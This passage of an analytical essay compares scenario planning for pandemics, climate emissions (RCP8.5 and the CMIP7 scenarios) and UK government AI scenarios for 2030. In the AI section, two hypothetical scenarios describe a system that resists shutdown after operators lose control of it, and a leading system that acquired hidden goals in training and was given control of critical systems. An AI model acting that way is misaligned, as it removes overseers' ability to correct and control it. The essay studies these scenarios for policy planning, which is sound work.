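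A hospital that has planned for a surge of patients and absent staff can use much of the plan whichever virus is responsible. But diseases with similar consequences may need different measures to stop them. Officials expected influenza to spread whatever they did, and their worst case left out any attempt to control it. They expected basic contact tracing to contain the SARS-like disease. Nobody planned for a disease that might infect millions of people but might still be slowed by testing, contact tracing and isolation, so nobody worked out how to do these things on a national scale.

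### The Inquiry's findings and the officials' defence

Hallett found five flaws in the risk assessments. Officials had relied on a single pandemic scenario, paid too little attention to preventing illness and death, and neglected the way one emergency can set off others. They had also taken too little account of vulnerable people and long-term risks such as poor public health, and had not connected their assessments to what the country could do in a crisis.

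The third flaw also affected the response. Because officials had not considered lockdowns in advance, they had not assessed the damage lockdowns might cause. A government board pointed out this gap in 2022 and noted that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020.

Several departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight. Hallett rejected this because the outbreaks of SARS and of MERS, a related disease that appeared in 2012, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Her strongest evidence consists of documents from before 2020:

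- In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the previous year's swine flu pandemic, warned that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.
- In February 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called an outbreak of a new disease likely, but said it could not suggest any further estimate of likelihood or impact. The health department still used SARS as the sole basis for its scenario.
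- In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment unevenly in decisions about prevention.
- Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it, received only interim and internal plans from public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

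Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her unit aimed to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly in an emergency, and it did not have the staff to work through many pandemic scenarios. That is a fair reason not to prepare dozens of scenarios, but adding one for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza would not have taken much more work. It would have shown officials that they had little testing and tracing capacity to adapt. They would still have had to persuade ministers to pay for that capacity, so the extra scenario might not have made the country much better prepared.

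Hallett recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, including several versions of each kind of risk. She wanted them to consider prevention, how risks combine, effects on vulnerable people and the country's actual capabilities. She also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, that likelihood should carry less weight.

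This last piece of advice is less convincing. Officials chose influenza as their model partly because they thought it was the most likely pandemic, but giving likelihood less weight would not have helped them identify which other pandemics to consider. Planners with a limited budget still need some idea of how likely each threat is. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, made nearly the opposite complaint about the first weeks of 2020. He told the Inquiry that the government had thought too much about whether the worst case would occur and too little about what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

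### What the government has changed

Before Hallett reported, officials had already replaced the influenza scenario in the 2022 assessment with a generic pandemic scenario that assumed no particular route of transmission. They listed a new coronavirus, a new enterovirus and a new sexually transmitted infection as variations.

They have since partly reversed this change. The Cabinet Office now bases the worst case on a respiratory disease, because experts consider that the most likely cause of the next pandemic, judging by those since 1900. The government says it also prepares for diseases that spread by the other main routes: blood and sexual contact, touch, food and water, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Assuming a respiratory disease is much less restrictive than assuming influenza, and would have covered Covid-19, though not HIV.

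In its January 2025 reply to Hallett, the UK government said it had strengthened the national risk assessment, brought in more outside challenge and designed a programme of emergency exercises. It accepted that planning should not rest on one scenario. That July, the Cabinet Office's progress report, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), marked Hallett's first recommendation, on simpler structures, as closed, but not the one on risk assessment.

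The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) went further in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which sets out a separate worst case for each health hazard it covers, including bloodborne, gastrointestinal and insect-borne diseases. Pulse reported that a new coronavirus has its own entry. Planners can now compare several diseases, which partly answers Hallett's criticism. But she also asked for a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and one worst case per disease does not provide that.

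The Cabinet Office's scenario for a smaller outbreak, *Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease*, also retains the old assumption that infected people show visible symptoms before, or as soon as, they can pass the disease on. This was broadly true of SARS and is one reason health authorities could contain it. But many people with Covid-19 infected others before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill, and Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure of Britain's preparations largely on nobody having anticipated this. The assumption may be reasonable for an outbreak that officials manage to contain, but planners who use it will not find out whether their border checks and contact tracing would work against a disease that spreads before or without symptoms.

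### Disease X and the move to virus families

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, WHO began listing diseases that could cause an international emergency and lacked adequate vaccines and drugs. It wanted to direct research towards them before the next outbreak. Experts compared candidate diseases by factors such as how easily they spread between people, how many patients they kill and what countermeasures already exist.

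WHO's February 2018 list included Ebola and Marburg, Lassa fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Rift Valley fever, Zika, Nipah and its relatives, and MERS and SARS. WHO left out influenza because other programmes already covered it. The last entry was Disease X, which stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. By including it, WHO encouraged funders to support work useful against many diseases, such as vaccine technologies that researchers can quickly adapt to a new virus.

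In *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024), WHO moved from planning for individual diseases to planning for whole families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and a group of bacteria, 1,652 pathogens in all. They considered how each family spreads, how severe its diseases are, and which tests, vaccines and treatments exist. They then named "priority" pathogens for researchers to work on, which are known threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. They also named "prototype" pathogens, which are good models for their relatives, so research on them may help against family members that nobody has discovered yet.

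This can work because related viruses often have similar proteins and enter cells in similar ways. Coronaviruses are the best example. Before 2020, researchers working on MERS had learned how to hold the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, in the shape that immune systems most need to recognise. Vaccine makers used the same method against Covid-19, and the first volunteer received a trial dose in March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The MERS research was very useful even though a finished MERS vaccine might have been little use against Covid-19.

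Planning by family also affects whether research is worthwhile. Suppose a family has 20 members, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a pandemic in the planning period, and that research on any one of them is worthwhile only if the chance is above 4%. A planner who considers them one at a time will reject research on all 20. But the chance that at least one of them causes a pandemic is almost 10%, so research that helps against the whole family is worthwhile if it costs the same as research on one member.

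The benefit depends on how much the members of a family have in common, which varies between families. Decades of research on some viruses have also failed to produce a vaccine or cure. DHSC points out that HIV, which caused the last major non-respiratory pandemic to affect the UK, still has neither. And a new pathogen might come from a family that experts had considered harmless.

### Is a placeholder too vague to plan for?

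Officials cannot order a vaccine against Disease X or calculate how many hospital beds it would fill. They could describe almost any spending on health or research as preparation for it, and nobody could easily show that the money had been wasted. A named disease at least gives planners something to test. Hammond's concern about staff time also applies, because planners who have to consider every possible pathogen may never finish a plan for any of them.

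Supporters of the idea can reply that planners do not need a disease's name if they can describe it. Infection Control Today reported on a project, published in 2018 by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that reviewed the literature and interviewed more than 120 experts to identify the traits of a pathogen that could cause a global catastrophe. The team concluded that it would most likely spread through the air, infect people who had no immunity, kill a low but significant share of patients, and be contagious before symptoms appeared or while they were mild. This description fits Covid-19 fairly well, and it was written at least a year and a half before anyone had heard of the disease. British planners at the time had no scenario that combined these features in a new virus.

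The description of a likely pathogen can also become too narrow. When the UK government put Disease X in its 2026 risk register, officials needed numbers to score it. They rated its impact as catastrophic, put its chance of occurring within five years at 5–25%, and assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms. The government's guide to the register warns that the true share could be higher or lower. Readers who ignore the warning could plan too narrowly for this version of Disease X, as they once did for influenza.

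Planning by route of transmission is one way to plan specifically without assuming which disease will come. In a national exercise called Pegasus, the government chose to test a scenario unlike previous pandemics. DHSC used the exercise to try out a draft response plan for respiratory diseases, and committed to adapting it in 2026 for the other four routes. The measures differ a good deal by route. Officials would need to control insects if mosquitoes carried the disease, and to find and deal with the source if it spread through food or water.

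## Climate science and its highest-emission scenario

Climate researchers know a great deal about how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but how much people will emit by 2100 depends on choices that nobody has made yet. Researchers therefore run their models on a small set of emission scenarios. For years, many studies relied on a very high-emission scenario called RCP8.5, which some readers, including other scientists, mistook for a forecast. In April 2026, the researchers who design the scenarios said that emissions on that scale had become implausible.

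### How researchers choose a few futures

Integrated assessment models simulate how population, the economy, energy use and climate policy might produce emissions, and Earth system models calculate what those emissions would do to the climate. Earth system models need so much computing that research centres can run only a few scenarios. A group called ScenarioMIP therefore chooses a common set for each round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which dozens of centres run the same experiments and compare the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses the results but does not design the scenarios.

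Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the set of scenarios for the seventh round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wanted the set to span a wide range of emissions and to include both rising and falling greenhouse gas concentrations, because the climate may behave differently in each case. A wide range also gives a clearer signal, because strong warming stands out from the climate's natural year-to-year variation more than weak warming does. The group asks centres to repeat each run at least five times, and expects the low scenarios to need more repeats because they are hard to tell apart.

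The warming estimates in the table come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), which ran all seven scenarios through a simple climate model. Results from the full models are due later in 2026.

| Scenario | Course of emissions | Warming in 2100 above 1850–1900 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments abandon climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
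| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then a fall to net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a fall to net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts that will probably keep warming below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Cuts that return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest plausible overshoot | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
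| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts and a larger overshoot, then net removal of greenhouse gases | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They set no numerical threshold, admit that the judgment is subjective, and give no probabilities. They expect the scenarios at the two ends of the range to be less likely than those in the middle, but leave other researchers to estimate how much less.

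### The dispute over probabilities

Climate scientists were already arguing in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to emission scenarios. The IPCC had recently issued a set of scenarios and described them all as equally sound. The American climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in a *Nature* article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), with a standfirst stating that to combat global warming, we must first assess how likely it is. Schneider argued that if experts gave officials no probabilities, the officials would invent their own with less knowledge of the subject.

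A reader who assumed that all seven of the 2026 scenarios were equally likely would put the chance of ending the century below 2°C at three in seven, or 43%. But the designers included three low scenarios to study the Paris Agreement's temperature goals closely, and they never claimed that low warming was likely. If they had included only one, the same reader would have put the chance at one in five.

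Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Nature* that probabilities for human choices would be spurious and would hide how little anyone knew. Scientists can estimate a physical quantity, such as how strongly the climate responds to CO2, from observations, but they have no comparable observations for the politics and technology of 2080. People may also change course in response to the projections.

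Climate researchers have since compromised by giving a probability range for the warming that would follow from each emission path, as in the last column of the table, but no probability for the path itself. Van Vuuren and colleagues say recent attempts to put probabilities on emissions depend on subjective judgments that the field does not widely share. Bodies that write scenarios for AI, including the Government Office for Science, have mostly made the same choice.

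### What RCP8.5 assumed

RCP8.5 was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers developed around 2011 for the fifth round of CMIP. The number is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change that greenhouse gases cause in the Earth's energy balance. In its 2013 report, the IPCC estimated that this pathway would warm the world by 4.3°C by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2–5.4°C.

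According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), two critics calculated in 2017 that global coal use would have to grow fivefold by the end of the century to reach that level, an increase they called "exceptionally unlikely". In the scenario, population also grows quickly, towards 12 billion, according to Blackmon's hostile commentary, *The IPCC’s Cancelled RCP 8.5 Scenario Never Had a Thing to do With Science*.

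These assumptions looked less strange in 2011. Over the previous decade, global CO2 emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, and cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. The developers meant RCP8.5 to represent the high end of published scenarios without climate policy, at roughly the 90th percentile. That percentile is a rank among the no-policy scenarios that modellers had chosen to publish, so it does not imply a 10% chance of something worse.

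### From high-end case to "business as usual"

Modellers call a scenario without climate policy a "baseline" and use it to measure what a policy would achieve. RCP8.5 came from the top of a wide range of baselines, but the set of four pathways included none of the others. The set had three pathways with lower emissions and one very high pathway without climate policy. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reef research, describes them as one ambitious pathway, two moderate ones and a "business-as-usual" scenario, RCP8.5. In ordinary English, business as usual is what will happen if nobody changes anything, so calling RCP8.5 by that name presented an extreme hypothetical scenario as the expected future.

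In 2019, Hausfather reported in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that people often used the label and that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on RCP8.5. Detlef van Vuuren, who leads the design of the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome".

Whether the mistake matters depends on how someone uses the scenario. An engineer who asks whether a dam would survive the climate of RCP8.5 needs only to believe that such a climate is possible. An economist who uses RCP8.5 to calculate the benefits of a policy assumes it is what will happen without that policy. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korean policy, treated RCP8.5, with 4.8°C of warming, as the result of continuing current emissions. It estimated what policy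 could achieve by comparing the damage under RCP8.5 with the damage under RCP4.5, a medium pathway with 2.8°C of warming. But global emissions over the past decade have followed RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5, so the study probably credited new policy with much improvement that would have happened anyway.

### The argument of 2020

In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters, in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. A month earlier Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, rather than the typically cited 3–5°C, according to a critical response by the climate scientist Michael Mann, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). Mann noted that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied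 heavily on Hausfather's earlier article. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the point "just not very substantive".

That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions under RCP8.5 were within 1% of the historical total. They also compared the pathways with projections by the International Energy Agency. If countries kept only the policies already in place, RCP8.5 would overstate total emissions by 77 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2030 and 235 billion by 2050, while RCP4.5 would understate them by 88 billion and 386 billion. They concluded that RCP8.5 was the best match until mid-century, and that its emissions in 2100 were still "highly plausible".

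Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. A running total changes slowly, so it can stay close to a pathway for years after annual emissions have diverged from it. RCP8.5 was also only the nearest of four pathways, and their opponents replied that two newer medium scenarios fitted much better by the same method than the successor to RCP8.5. A good fit to 2050 is also little evidence for the coal boom that RCP8.5 assumes by 2100. Schwalm and his co-authors had a reasonable case for shorter-term planning, such as designing a drainage system to last 30 years. Hausfather and Peters had the stronger case on emissions in the second half of the century, and the flattening of emissions growth has since strengthened it.

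### The 2026 revision

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the new scenarios on 7 April 2026. They write that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, which replaced RCP8.5 in the sixth round, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions trends. ScenarioMIP released the final emissions data on 1 September.

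In the new High scenario, the world emits 55 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. To reach even that level, the designers had to assume that countries abandon their climate policies and stop cooperating, and that clean technology develops slowly. They state that High is "clearly" not a business-as-usual scenario, and they no longer include a baseline without any climate policy. Hausfather ran the highest scenarios of the three previous generations through the same simple model and got 4.6°C, 4.9°C and 4.6°C of warming in 2100, compared with 3.3°C for High.

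Part of this fall reflects progress in limiting emissions. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010, and that people had since made it so by slowing the growth of emissions. But Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path of current policies to progress, and the rest to the old scenario never having been a likely baseline. This split is a rough estimate, because nobody can observe how emissions would have grown without climate policy. The bottom of the range has also moved, because the designers no longer think the world can avoid overshooting 1.5°C.

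The revision came nine years after critics had described the coal assumptions as exceptionally unlikely. CMIP rounds last six to eight years. In the sixth round, five years passed between the emissions data and the final climate runs, so some of the projected years had already passed when the results appeared. Studies of impacts came later still. A scenario can therefore stay in use long after the evidence for it has weakened.

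Better probabilities might have sped things up. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* used probabilistic projections, which ScenarioMIP declines to make, and put the chance of emissions exceeding SSP5-8.5 in 2100 at well below 1%. That number depends on the assumptions behind the projections, as Grübler and Nakicenovic would have pointed out. But Schneider was right that users assign their own probabilities when experts don't provide them. By calling RCP8.5 business as usual, users effectively gave it a probability that was far too high. Even a rough range from the experts, with a statement of how little they trusted it, would probably have done less harm.

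### Critics and defenders

On 16 May 2026, President Trump announced on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that it neither owned the scenarios nor ran the models. RCP8.5 was never a forecast, but people had called it business as usual for years, which made the president's mistake easy to make. His administration had described the problem more accurately a year earlier, in an executive order that said presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome was misleading. Many climate scientists agree that it is. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that dropping the highest scenarios was neither new nor controversial among them, and *RCP8.5 Update* (Rice, 2026) repeats Schmidt's description of the change as normal updating.

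The old scenario's developers labelled it a high-end case at a time when coal use was growing fast, which does not support Blackmon's view that it is a political tool for frightening people into action. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. makes a better criticism in AEI's *The apocalypse machine rolls on*. He complains that the designers picked their "highest plausible scenario" without formally assessing plausibility, and that they prefer the most extreme scenario available. Van Vuuren and colleagues partly concede this by calling the judgment subjective. They also acknowledge that High assumes the burning of considerably more fossil fuel than companies could extract from all known reserves at today's prices, though less than the estimated total in the ground. In July, Pielke pointed out in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that the final version of High was lower again than the provisional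 one.

### Why keep an extreme scenario?

A scenario can be worth studying even if it is unlikely. Some dangers appear only at high levels of warming, such as the loss of an ice sheet or the failure of measures that protect people at 2°C, and researchers who never simulate that much warming will not find them. Schneider defended this kind of work in *The worst-case scenario*. He explored a world with 1,000 parts per million of CO2 and recalled briefing an American senator in 1988 on climate surprises whose details were unclear.

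The world could also become very hot without very high emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive to CO2 than the central estimate, or warming may release more carbon from soils and forests than expected. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which runs CMIP, warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming under the new High scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Even in the Medium scenario, the top of Hausfather's range is 3.9°C, with about a 5% chance of more warming than that. Suppose aprotective measure guards against damage that begins at 3.9°C and is worth buying if the chance of that damage is above 4%. It would then still be worth buying for a planner who is sure that emissions will never approach those of RCP8.5.

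Extreme runs also help researchers train emulators, which are fast statistical substitutes for the large climate models and need training simulations that cover a wide range of conditions. But every extra scenario takes computing time from the others, and the history of RCP8.5 suggests that readers will ignore a caveat in the original paper. Researchers could reduce that risk by labelling such runs by the warming they explore, for example as a "4°C test". Engineers could still use the run to check a dam, and economists would have less reason to mistake it for the path the world is expected to follow.

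## The UK government's five AI scenarios for 2030

Officials who plan for AI don't know how capable the technology will become or how a given level of capability would affect jobs, security or relations between countries. They have no equivalent of the models climate researchers use to estimate how a given amount of CO2 would affect temperatures. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, reduced the possibilities to five scenarios for 2030. It built them partly by morphological analysis, in which analysts list every combination of the possible states of several factors and remove the combinations that contradict themselves. In June 2026 it replaced the 2023 scenarios with five new ones.

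### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science prepared the first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and peer review.

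The team began with 27 uncertainties, such as how much companies would invest and whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. For each, it described two extreme but plausible states for 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
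| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems answer requests under human oversight | Systems act without human input, improve themselves and set their own goals |
| Access | A few large technology companies control the best systems | Many start-ups and open-source developers run their own |
| Safety | Safety methods keep pace with new systems | Safety methods fall behind |
| Use | People and businesses rely on AI every day | AI has a smaller place in daily life |
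| Global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources, and conflict increases |

Five uncertainties with two states each give 32 combinations. The office called the two-state version "unrealistically binary" but needed it to keep the number manageable.

The analysts then checked every pair of states from different uncertainties to see whether the two could plausibly occur together. The five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with four combinations of states, so there were 40 pairs of states to judge. That is more than the 32 full combinations, but a pair is easier to judge than a whole future. Excluding one pair removes every full combination that contains it. The other three uncertainties can each take two states, so this removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, a quarter of the total.

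Later exclusions usually remove fewer than eight futures, because earlier ones have already removed some of the same futures. Call the uncertainties A to E, and choose one extreme of each. Suppose the chosen extremes of A and B cannot occur together, nor can those of B and C, C and D, or D and E. These four exclusions would cut the list from 32 to 24, then 20, 16 and 13. The office also ended up with 13, although its description of the method does not list the pairs it excluded. Four judgments about pairs can therefore be enough to cut the list from 32 to 13, and a single mistaken judgment can wrongly remove up to eight futures.

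Experts voted on the 13 remaining scenarios to help choose the final five. The Government Office for Science wanted scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", and in 2026 it described the same vote as a search for the most "diverse and informative" ones. It considered a scenario "plausible" if the experts generally felt it could happen. The team also had to combine the states coherently and describe events that might lead to each scenario by 2030.

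### The 2026 scenarios

For the update, the Government Office for Science worked with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department. It treated job losses and AI use as separate uncertainties, because how widely people use AI is distinct from what happens to their jobs. As in 2023, it scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, but it updated what the two ends of each scale mean. Six uncertainties scored this way have 15,625 possible combinations, but the office does not describe a second round of elimination and voting. It seems to have kept the themes of the earlier scenarios, rewritten the narratives and added one new scenario.

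The five scenarios follow three trajectories of AI progress. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, progress accelerates until AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
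|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Scenarios with the same capability score can turn out very differently. In Slow Burn, businesses restrict what AI may do, a market correction in 2028 temporarily slows the economy, and defences keep up with most attacks. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses, criminals and hostile states all adopt them cheaply, and operators occasionally lose control of a system that then resists being shut down.

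In two of the scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, wages rise and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves the UK. In a third scenario, Take-Off, AI systems begin to automate AI research and improve rapidly. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, and people have given it control of critical systems because they are racing against rivals.

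A score of 1 is the lowest level the office considers plausible for 2030, not today's level. Even at capability 1, AI writes nearly all software and completes some tasks that would take an experienced person days. In the 2023 scenarios, the lowest level was a system limited to "call and response". By February 2026, according to figures the office cites from the research organisation METR, leading systems could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. The lower end of the 2023 range had become obsolete less than halfway to 2030. The office replaced the range after about two and a half years, faster than the six to eight years between rounds of climate scenarios, but for some of that time departments were using a badly outdated lower bound.

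### What changed since 2023

Annex C of the 2026 report matches each scenario with its predecessor. Slow Burn replaces "AI Disappoints", because the Government Office for Science now considers AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if the underlying models no longer improved quickly, companies could still find new uses for them. The office lowered the adoption score from 2 to 1 to show the least adoption it considers plausible. It says it raised the access score from 1 to 2, but the access score in the scenario itself is 3.

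Open Frontier replaces "AI Wild West" and gives more attention to the benefits of open models. The office lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. But the office also redefined the scale, so the lower score does not mean that the AI is less capable than in the old scenario.

For Transformation Economy, formerly "AI Disrupts the Workforce", the office raised adoption from 3 to 5, reasoning that AI could not displace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it. Neither the elimination of pairs nor the expert review had removed this inconsistency from the 2023 scenario. The original team had included the effects on jobs in its uncertainty about use, which probably made the inconsistency harder to see.

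Take-Off combines two earlier scenarios, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI". Both had a capability score of 5, but their safety scores were 4 and 1. The office gave Take-Off a safety score of 1, which it says reflects the scenario's themes more accurately. It also lowered the global cooperation score from 2 to 1, because a race between countries is central to the new scenario.

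The merger simplified the set but removed useful contrasts. In 2023, a department could compare a scenario with very capable, fairly safe AI to one with very capable, unsafe AI. Now the only scenario with the highest capability also has the lowest security, so a department whose plan fails in Take-Off cannot easily tell whether high capability or low security caused the failure.

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" also scored only 2 for use, which made it a scenario of high capability and low adoption. After the office merged it, no scenario in the new set had that combination. The office lists this gap among its limitations, acknowledging that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable.

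### The hopeful scenario and the missing government

In 2023 the Government Office for Science deliberately left largely favourable futures out of its five AI scenarios for 2030. It wanted officials to use the scenarios to test new policies, so it assumed the UK government would introduce none. Because most of the experts it consulted thought policy would be needed to control the risks, a good outcome without new policy seemed out of place.

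Three years later the office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This is sensible, because a department that considers only bad futures may spend heavily on restrictions and never ask whether it could take advantage of a better one. But adding a scenario for balance doesn't show that it is plausible.

Augmented Growth also comes close to breaking the rule against including British policy. In that scenario, allies including the European Union and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so it must have helped to set the standards or at least accepted them. An official who uses this scenario to test a proposal for international safety rules is testing it in a world that already has such rules. The experts seem to have been right to object that it is hard to write a hopeful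 scenario without including some of the policy that would make it possible.

Leaving British policy out of the other scenarios lets officials see what their own proposal would add. Climate modellers used scenarios without climate policy in the same way, and many readers mistook one of them for the expected future. The office guards against this by stating that its scenarios are not predictions. In 2023 it also said it was implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030. Journalists and ministers who see only a summary of Take-Off may miss both warnings.

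### What a vote for "informative" futures can leave out

Experts who vote for a diverse set have a reason to reject scenarios that resemble each other, even if those are the most likely. Suppose four of the 13 surviving scenarios were variations on one future and together had a 60% chance of being close to the truth. A panel looking for diversity would probably keep one of the four, and a reader who considered the final five equally likely would then give that future a 20% chance. Voting for "interesting" or "informative" scenarios may also exclude dull ones, such as a world in which AI improves moderately and most institutions adapt moderately well. Experts might learn very little from such a future, but it could be the one in which a department is most likely to waste money on preparations.

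Diversity is still a sensible goal for a small set, since five similar scenarios would be a poor test of any plan. But the office gives no likelihoods to correct the impression that the selection creates. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

The Government Office for Science nevertheless makes some forecasts. It thinks the few companies that dominate the most advanced AI are likely to maintain or increase their dominance until 2030. That makes Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, less likely than the scenarios in which a few American firms lead. The office also describes its middle trajectory as a continuation of current trends, which many readers will take to mean the expected one. The office could make these judgments clearer by attaching them to the scenarios, even if only as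 rough probability ranges with a note on how weak the evidence is.

The five chosen scenarios also leave some questions untested. In both the 2023 and 2026 sets, the scenarios with the widest access to AI have poor safety or security scores, so a department cannot use either set to test how its policy would work if open models turned out to be safe. In 2023 no scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation, but the office concluded from the set that stronger international collaboration was a "low regret" measure, one that would help in any future. That conclusion may well be right, but the office had no scenario with strong cooperation to compare with the five in which it was weak or middling.

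The office acknowledges other weaknesses. In 2023 it warned that it might have missed evidence or points of view because it worked quickly, and that parts of the scenarios might soon be out of date. In 2026 it noted that shortages of computing power or energy could limit the use of AI in more futures than it described. It concentrated on job losses and said less about job quality, loneliness or inequality. It also thought public trust might be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led governments to intervene. The scenarios exclude such intervention by design.

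### Other ways to choose

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used morphological analysis for the five scenarios it published in July 2025. Its staff reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and ruling out one pair of answers to two different questions removes 128 of them. The staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised these after feedback from 20 experts. They considered giving likelihoods but decided against it.

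They also discarded combinations they thought irrelevant to policymakers, including worlds in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse. They left these out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. This is more candid than a vote for "interesting" scenarios, but a government deciding whether to restrict open models also needs to know what it would lose by restricting them if they were harmless. The set gives it little help with that.

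The two teams' judgments also differed. The centre ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would make AI a security priority without rapid gains from such research. The British office kept a similar scenario, Open Frontier, in which progress is slow but the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence. Morphological analysis counts combinations systematically, but the results still depend on which outcomes each team believes can occur together.

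*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the centre's five scenarios year by year, with more than one ending. In the first, called The Plateau, progress slows until a leading company risks a training run five times larger than any before it. If the run disappoints, investment collapses and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and cyberattacks spread. The two endings resemble Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but the centre identifies an event that separates them, which a government could use as a trigger for reviewing its plans. The British office leaves departments to work out what signs to watch for.

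The resemblance is only weak evidence that both teams chose the right scenarios. The centre knew of the 2023 British scenarios and took them as support for its choice of method. Two experts, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also advised both the centre and the 2026 British project.

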